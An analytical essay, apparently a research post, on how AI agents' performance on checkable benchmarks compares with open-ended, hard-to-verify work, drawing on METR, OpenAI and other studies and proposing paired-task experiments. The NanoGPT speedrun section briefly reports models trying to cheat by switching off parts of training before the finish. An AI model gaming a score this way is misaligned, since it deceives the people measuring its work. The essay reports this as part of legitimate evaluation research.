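An agent that can't check its work can't notice and fix its mistakes, which makes the task itself harder. If only the evaluator can't check the work, the task is the same, but models have probably had less practice at that kind of work. Reinforcement learning on automatically scored attempts has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

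Such tasks are also rare in benchmarks. METR's original paper, which Witkin quotes on this point, says that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) adds that in real workplaces the goal may change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

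Slow feedback may be the hardest part to train for. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that AI graders, human preferences and simulated research won't be enough to teach "research taste", the ability to pick promising ideas. The reason given is that even peer review often can't show how much an idea will matter. But human researchers also get little clear feedback on their ideas. Slow feedback therefore explains a difference between AI and people only if people learn more from the little they get, or have some other source of good taste.

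### METR's open-ended tasks

METR tested judgement more directly for its November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues on public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, METR employees considered none of the models' evaluations useful, and the models graded arguments worse than people did.

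Designing an evaluation depends heavily on judgement. An evaluation can run without errors and still measure something nobody needs to know, and the agent can't discover this by testing the code. But a design can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as a loophole in the scoring or knowing too little about what METR has already tried.

Grading philosophical arguments is a cleaner test of judgement because the model only has to recognize a good argument. It is also a much shorter task than a research project, so length is unlikely to explain the models' weaker performance.

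Newsroom America reports a comparison with people only for the philosophical arguments. The verdict on the evaluations shows that designing them is hard for AI, but people outside METR might also struggle to propose evaluations its researchers would use. Measuring the difference would require METR's researchers to score proposals from people and models without knowing their source. It would also require knowing how long the people had worked. A verdict of "not useful" would hide any progress that fell short of usefulness.

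Comparisons with human grades have their own difficulty, which is that the grades may be wrong. Suppose experts sort arguments into good and bad, and each expert is right with probability q. Another judge, who is right with probability r and makes independent mistakes, will agree with an expert at a rate of

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

If each expert is right 85% of the time, two experts agree only 74.5% of the time, and a judge who was always right would agree with an expert 85% of the time. A model that is right 65% of the time would agree with an expert 60.5% of the time. The model is 20 points less accurate than the experts, but it agrees with an expert only 14 points less often than another expert does.

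Noisy grades can therefore make AI look closer to people than it is, whereas shared opinions can make the gap look larger than it is. If the people who supply the reference grades studied the same philosophy as the people who compete with the models, the two groups will make some of the same mistakes and agree more often than their accuracy justifies.

Less training on such tasks could explain both of METR's results, since developers can't easily reward a model for a useful evaluation or a fair grade. This explanation would matter for forecasts, because a weakness caused by lack of practice could shrink quickly if developers found a way to train for it, but it would make little difference to someone deciding what to delegate today. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks was no surprise, but that understanding it more fully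 would take much more work.

### Passing tests and satisfying a maintainer

An earlier METR study, from August 2025, gives more precise numbers because it graded the same work in two ways. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simple scaffold, 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to fix each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR then ran the maintainers' tests for their own fixes on the agent's code. The agent had not seen these tests.

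METR also reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts by hand. The reviewers asked whether a maintainer could merge the change, meaning accept it into the project, without substantial extra work. They excluded attempts in which the agent had found the original fix online.

The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 points. None of the 15 changes that METR reviewed could be merged as it stood, including the four that had passed every test.

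| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, so the usual formula predicts 44% success on 1.3-hour tasks, which is close to the 38% that passed the tests. However, none of 15 changes were mergeable. The true rate of mergeable changes could still be as high as 22%, but even that would imply a time horizon of only about 18 minutes.

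The maintainers took 1.3 hours to produce documented, tested code that the project accepted, whereas the automatic tests checked only whether the agent's code worked. Scoring by tests alone therefore measures the agent on only part of the work that the maintainers did in that time.

But much of what was missing required little judgement. Programs can detect formatting and type errors, so the agent could have checked for these itself. A project's expectations for tests and documentation are usually visible in neighboring files. Only the last row of the table lists mainly matters of judgement, such as whether code is brittle or hard to read. METR notes that each failure might be easy to fix if someone pointed it out.

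A longer list of requirements also lowers the success rate, even when no single requirement is especially hard for AI. If a change has to meet five independent requirements and the agent meets each one 75% of the time, it meets all five only 24% of the time. The reviewed changes were worse than in this example, since every one had at least three of the five problems.

Missing context is a less likely explanation. Contributors to the two projects discuss their work in public, and METR read every issue and found none that needed private information. However, the maintainers already knew their project's conventions, while the agent had to look for them. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and unusually high standards for documentation and tests. METR expects that agents may do better on software with looser standards, and that a more elaborate scaffold could help.

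METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the agent's changes mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. These are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original fixes, but if they are right, starting from the agent's code would save almost half of the maintainers' 1.3 hours. However, METR reported that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools in the controlled trial from which it took the issues. The repair estimates leave out the time to write instructions, wait for the agent and find the faults in its code. Faults may take longest to find when the code passes its tests and looks finished.

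Newer agents seem to do better. METR's *Notes* summarizes a March 2026 study in which maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes by recent agents that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. In the 2025 study, none of the four test-passing changes was mergeable, a result that would occur only 6% of the time if half of such changes were mergeable. Either agents improved or the 2025 projects were stricter, and the comparison can't show which.

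A rejection rate of one half is still a large penalty. If an agent passes the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers would merge half of those changes, its success rate falls to 40%. With the typical slope, that is like making the tasks about eight times as long. But maintainers also reject changes from people, so not all of the penalty is specific to AI. People usually get comments and a chance to revise. METR warns that the benchmark scores may overstate how useful agents are "without more elicitation or human feedback".

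### Choosing ideas when the score is clear

For its expenditure horizon, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a model-training contest with a clear goal and a numerical score. The contest therefore tests an agent's choice of ideas without relying on a human grader's standards. Contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps since May 2024.

The Decoder reports that METR had six AI models continue from the 78th record, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates that each 1% gain takes $2,500 of human labor, so people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000.

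The expenditure horizons suggest where the agents fell behind. At the highest horizon, $3,300, a person would gain about 1.3%, so the agent must have gained about that much too. If that agent was Opus 4.8, it made nearly all of its 1.5% gain with the first third of its budget and then seems to have run out of good ideas.

The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be used, but many weren't very original. He called one low-level optimization by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one" and described most of the others as parameter adjustments. This fits Greenblatt's view that agents do well at gradual improvement but struggle with tasks that require novel ideas. If a clear score were enough for agents to do well, they should have done better in this contest.

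The feedback in this contest is less helpful than a passing or failing test, though. One percent of a two-minute run is about a second, so an agent has to repeat its runs to tell a real gain from luck, and each run costs money. The models also tried to cheat, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish, so a faster time does not prove that the improvement is legitimate.

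The comparison may also understate the agents' ability, because they started from a program that people had already optimized heavily. If the $2,500 partly reflects earlier gains that were easier to find, the next 1% would now cost people more than that, and the agents' expenditure horizons would be longer.

METR did not test the newer models Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which might do better. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions or stated goals, Opus 5 scored 30.2%, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. Working out the aim of a game takes some of the same skill as working out what to try in research. But a player can see the effect of a move at once and try again with little effort, which is seldom possible when testing a research idea.

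### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's internal data cover work the company wanted done, including work that no program can score. The table combines figures from its November 2026 report as given by OpenAI, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* and the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so the rows may overlap.

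| Type of work | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Agents do better at communication and analysis, where no test can establish that the work is good, than at building infrastructure, much of which tests can check. If judgement were the main obstacle, the opposite should hold. The low rate for training and evaluation environments fits METR's result on designing evaluations, but building an environment also takes a lot of ordinary programming.

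The order could easily reflect other differences between the tasks, such as length, which these rates do not account for. Code that has to work inside a large system also depends on knowledge of that system. The standard for success may also be lower for a message to colleagues than for code that millions of people will use.

Poor work is also easier to miss when nobody can check it quickly. TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look complete but contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. If an agent succeeds at 40% of analyses and reviewers miss 30% of the failures, the recorded success rate is 58%. Missed failures would inflate AI's recorded success rate most on tasks where its work is hardest to judge.

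Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. If they mostly delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, the recorded rates will be higher than for research work in general. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. These choices could also lower the rates, since researchers who come to trust their agents may start giving them harder work.

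OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers attributed every central idea to people, with models helping to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said an idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

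These answers are among the few direct reports on who chooses the ideas in real research, but the researchers were assessing their own contribution. They also said that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that needs close review. One had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses company data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths projected for the same success rate from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that the length of task agents could complete 80%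 of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than such projections imply.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. For the table below, the logistic curve is fitted through two points, as if every task in the shorter band were 2.8 hours long and every task in the longer band were 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
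| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Slope per doubling of length | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold. Naam therefore found slow growth partly because he used the 80% horizon. The 80% horizons are also far shorter than the tasks used to calculate them. With the usual slope of 0.6 and the same result on two-to-four-hour tasks, the October 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16. Naam's own figure of 16 minutes comes from a different calculation, which raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools.

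That adjustment matters because 80% horizons are very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of tasks fail because the request is impossible or a tool is broken. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must then succeed on 94% of the others. With the typical slope, these failures shorten the 80% horizon by four fifths but the 50% horizon by only a third. Naam reports that the uncertainty in his adjustment hardly affects his overall conclusions.

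The two sets of human times may also be for people with different levels of expertise. METR times skilled newcomers, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates refer to their own experienced staff, this difference alone could reduce the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold. Naam is right that the gaps are more than tenfold, but a factor of ten would account for over 60% of each on a logarithmic scale.

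A remaining 3.3-fold gap would lower a 50% success rate to about 26%. The need for judgement could explain some of this gap, but so could unclear requests, reliance on other people's systems, stricter reviewers or errors in the projected horizons. Naam's comparison is good evidence that a benchmark horizon doesn't transfer directly to research inside a company, but much weaker evidence about which property of the work causes the gap.

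### Whether the gap is closing

As with messiness, the effect on forecasts depends on whether AI is improving at judgement as fast as at checkable work. In its August 2025 study, METR saw the agent make decent though incomplete progress towards goals such as good documentation, and suggested that these abilities might be improving at a similar pace but from a lower level. If so, the eightfold penalty in the merging example would amount to a delay of about 13 months, which is three doublings at METR's 131-day doubling time.

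Progress on easily checked tasks may also be a poor guide to progress on tasks that depend on judgement. In a November 2026 assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index behind this estimate measures easily verified tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted their research and that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

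Outsiders can't easily examine the evidence for that assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

One way to close the gap would be to have AI models grade work that no program can score, and use the grades as training rewards. METR suggested in 2025 that if this worked well, the difference between passing tests and satisfying a reviewer would be less likely to be a lasting barrier. This training would probably work best for faults that a model can recognize but doesn't avoid, such as missing documentation. It may work less well for faults that the model doesn't recognize. In the philosophical-argument task, for example, a model that grades arguments less well than people do would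 pass its mistakes on to the models trained on its grades.

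## Changing one property of a task at a time

The most direct way to test whether a property makes a task harder for AI than for people is to create two versions of the task that differ only in that property and give both to people and agents. METR tried something close to this with one HCAST task, and a change that more than doubled the time people needed seemed to help the agent. Other researchers have made controlled changes to hundreds of coding tasks, but they rarely timed people, so most of their results show only what makes tasks harder for AI.

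### Why ratings and correlations fall short

Tasks that agents can easily check may also have published solutions, so a correlation can't show which property matters. Snodin's *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* and the study by Ge and colleagues both rate tasks without changing them, so they would have this problem even if their ratings were perfect. A statistical model can adjust for other properties only if someone has measured them.

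*Ambig-SWE* (2025) pairs each SWE-bench Verified issue with a vague version written for the study. It avoids naturally vague issues because they have no complete version to compare with. The disadvantage is that the invented issues differ from real vague ones, which contained more error messages, code snippets, links and unfinished sentences.

### How a paired comparison works

A paired comparison has four steps:

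1. Change one property of a task and check that the correct answer and the scoring stay the same.
2. Randomly assign people to one version each and time them. Nobody should attempt both, because solving one version gives away the answer to the other.
3. Run the same agents many times on both versions.
4. Compare the change in the agents' success with the change that the human times predict.

In log-odds, the change in excess success is

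ln(odds on new version / odds on old version) + β log₂(new human time / old human time)

A positive result means the change made the task easier for AI relative to people. The agent's time horizon cancels out, and so does any error that multiplies the measured times for both versions by the same factor, as can happen when contractors are slow with a particular tool.

### METR's scrambled files

In the original task, the agent has to search nested folders of research papers for one fact. The prompt asks how many tasks the best agent completed according to "the AR report". For the new version, Kwa and colleagues replaced the folder names with random numbers and the file names with meaningless ones such as "my_file". They also removed the report's name from the prompt and said only that the answer was in a file in a certain folder.

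| | Original | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 24 minutes | 53 minutes |
| o1's predicted success | 60% | 43% |
| o1's observed success | 34% | 50% |
| Excess success | −26 points | +7 points |

The predictions use o1's 39-minute horizon and assume the average slope METR found, 0.6 per doubling of the time people need. o1's success rate relative to the prediction rose by 33 percentage points. About half of the rise came from o1 succeeding more often and half from people taking longer. The original task was as hard for o1 as a typical task that takes people 84 minutes, although people needed only 24 minutes for it.

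The cause was a misleading name in the prompt. o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the report was named "ARA report", and then guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more broadly and found the report more often. None of METR's 16 messiness factors covers a misleading term in the instructions.

METR changed the prompt and the file names together, so the result can't show what either change did alone. Testing the new prompt with the original file names, and the original prompt with scrambled names, would separate the two effects. If METR's explanation is right, o1 should do better with the new prompt whatever the files are called, while scrambled names may be what slowed people down.

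The strength of the result also depends on what METR means by "about a hundred runs" across the two versions. With 100 runs of each, the 95% confidence interval for o1's 16-point improvement is roughly 2 to 30 points, and chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 50. With 50 runs of each, the interval is −3 to 35 points, and chance would produce such a difference about one time in ten. If some of the runs used other agents, the evidence is weaker still.

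The human times are less certain. Kwa and colleagues don't state how many people attempted each version. Given Alexander Barry's estimate of how much individual times vary, two people's times on equally long tasks would differ by a factor of 2.2 or more in about half of cases. With three people per version, the average times would differ that much in about a quarter of cases. But even if the scrambling had not slowed people at all, o1's excess would have risen by 16 points.

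### Requests with details removed

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) varied the request while keeping the code and the required fix the same. It turned 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro into families of requests, then reworded them and removed one kind of information after another. The table shows the average effect on four models.

| Change to the request | Change in success (points) |
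|---|---|
| Bug fixes: casual wording, same information | 0.0 |
| Bug fixes: no reproduction steps, environment details or additional information | −1.8 |
| Bug fixes: no description of the desired behavior | −8.0 |
| Feature requests: casual wording, same information | −1.8 |
| Feature requests: no explanation of why the feature is wanted | −3.4 |

Wording had no significant effect on any model, which fits Al-Haque and Johnson's finding that grammatical features barely improve predictions. Removing the description of the desired behavior significantly hurt the performance of all four models. Real users usually leave this description out. In 88% of their requests, they state only the problem, sometimes with minor extras, compared with 7% of benchmark issues. When Kim and colleagues made the benchmark's requests resemble real ones, success fell by an average of 6.4 points across seven models.

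Kim and colleagues did not time people, so these results show only that missing information makes tasks harder for AI. Removing the description of the desired behavior lowered AI's average success from 54.4% to 46.4%. By the formula above, the typical slope predicts the same drop when a task takes people about 1.4 times as long. If people slow down more than that without the description, the missing information hurts them more than it hurts AI.

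Other sets of paired tasks could also be given to people:

- *AM-Bench* (2026) has six variants of each task, three with ambiguous information and three with missing information, and a record of every change.
- *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varies the clarity of the instructions in 69 families of tasks about running software systems, while the environment stays the same.
- *Asking What Matters* (2026) has three rewrites of each of 500 software issues, with different kinds of information left out.
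- *LHAW* (2026) removes goals, constraints, inputs or context from long tasks and sorts the variants by how much this affected agents' results.

A comparison with people should include the variants that did not affect agents. Keeping only the variants that hurt agents would exaggerate the effect of missing information on AI.

### Unfamiliar and misleading names

Changing the code instead of the request can test whether agents rely on having seen a project before. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) consistently changed a project's own names, so that "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite", without changing how the program worked. On SWE-bench Verified, this lowered three models' success rates by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0.

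Chen and colleagues did not time people on either version. The drop could have occurred because agents had memorized the original projects, or because the new names describe the code less well, which would slow people too. To test the memory explanation, the researchers applied all their changes to 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model's success rate stayed at 17.3%, although the same changes had lowered it by 11.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. This supports that explanation, but the model solved only about 19 of the new issues. With an equally large drop in log-odds, it would have solved about six fewer, and a difference that small could be missed by chance.

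*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compares language models with people on much smaller tasks. The models had to predict the outputs of 20 short functions, a task that 50 computer science students had done in an earlier study. The table gives the accuracy of the students and the two strongest models on five versions of the functions.

| Version | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
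|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 64% | 45% |
| Meaningless names | 39% | 64% | 44% |
| Misleading names | 38% | 52% | 34% |
| Rearranged control flow | 34% | 57% | 38% |
| Meaningless names and rearranged control flow | 31% | 56% | 33% |

Students took longer once the names became meaningless, and then about equally long on all the altered versions. Meaningless names did not make the two models less accurate. Replacing meaningless names with misleading ones lowered the models' accuracy by 12 and 10 points but barely changed the students' speed or accuracy. Rearranging the control flow, which hides the order in which the code runs, lowered accuracy by about 6 to 7 points for both the students and the models.

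Results like this can show which properties affect AI and people differently. But this one covers only 20 functions and small models that had to work out the answer without running the code. An agent could run the function and read the output.

### Tests shown or hidden

Showing an agent the tests gives it feedback, but it can also clarify what the agent should build. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents write a whole software project from a description. Revealing the tests raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average test score from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of projects that passed every test from 3 to 18. Some of this gain may have come because the tests made explicit requirements that the description only implied.

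In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), letting agents see tests for a program's existing features, but not for the feature they had to add, raised success by only 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. These tests also revealed names and conventions that the new feature had to follow. In an experiment described in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), prompting agents to do more or less testing of their own changed success by at most 2.6 points. None of these comparisons included humans.

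*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of feedback better. Agents could submit up to 999 answers to the same task. In one condition, the agent was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, given a score. The table shows how much success rose after the first submission, averaged over six models.

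| Benchmark | Without feedback (points) | With feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback had a significant effect only on the first two benchmarks. The scoring probably understates the value of feedback, because an attempt counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. In real use, an agent without feedback would have to choose which answer to keep. The researchers did not test people, who would also benefit from knowing when an answer was wrong.

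### An experiment on feedback for people and agents

An experiment could compare the value of feedback for AI and people using 30 tasks that take people about an hour, each in three versions. Before submitting, the solver could use the scorer without limit in the first version, three times in the second, and not at all in the third. The scorer should return only a score, so that it doesn't reveal extra requirements, and only the final submission should count. A limit of three is reasonable because, with feedback, McFadyen and colleagues' agents made 90% of their gains within three to five submissions on four of the five benchmarks.

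Each person would attempt each task only once but would work under all three conditions, using different tasks for each, which would reduce the effect of differences in speed between people. Two successful attempts per version would total 180. About half of METR's paid attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, so this would take roughly 360 attempts, or 12 hours of work from each of 30 people. At METR's hourly rates, that would cost $18,000 to $36,000 before bonuses.

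With eight attempts per version, each agent would need 720 runs. If feedback has a similar effect on every task, an experiment of this size would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting an effect as large as that of doubling a task's length. If the effect varied a lot between tasks, the experiment would need more of them.

Without a scorer, some people will submit a wrong answer early. METR's usual method would exclude these failed attempts, which could hide much of the drop in human performance caused by losing feedback. The experiment should therefore report people's success rates as well as their times, count failures when estimating task length, and reward correct answers more than speed.

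Suppose people take 60 minutes with unlimited checks and 90 minutes with none. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, predicted success falls from 50% to 41%. If its actual success also falls by 9 points, feedback helps AI and people about equally. If it falls by 25 points, losing feedback lowers the agent's success by 16 points more than predicted from the human times. The version with three checks would help explain the larger drop. If three checks prevent most of the drop, the agent mainly needs to know whether its answer is right. If they prevent little of it, the agent depends on many rounds of trial and error.
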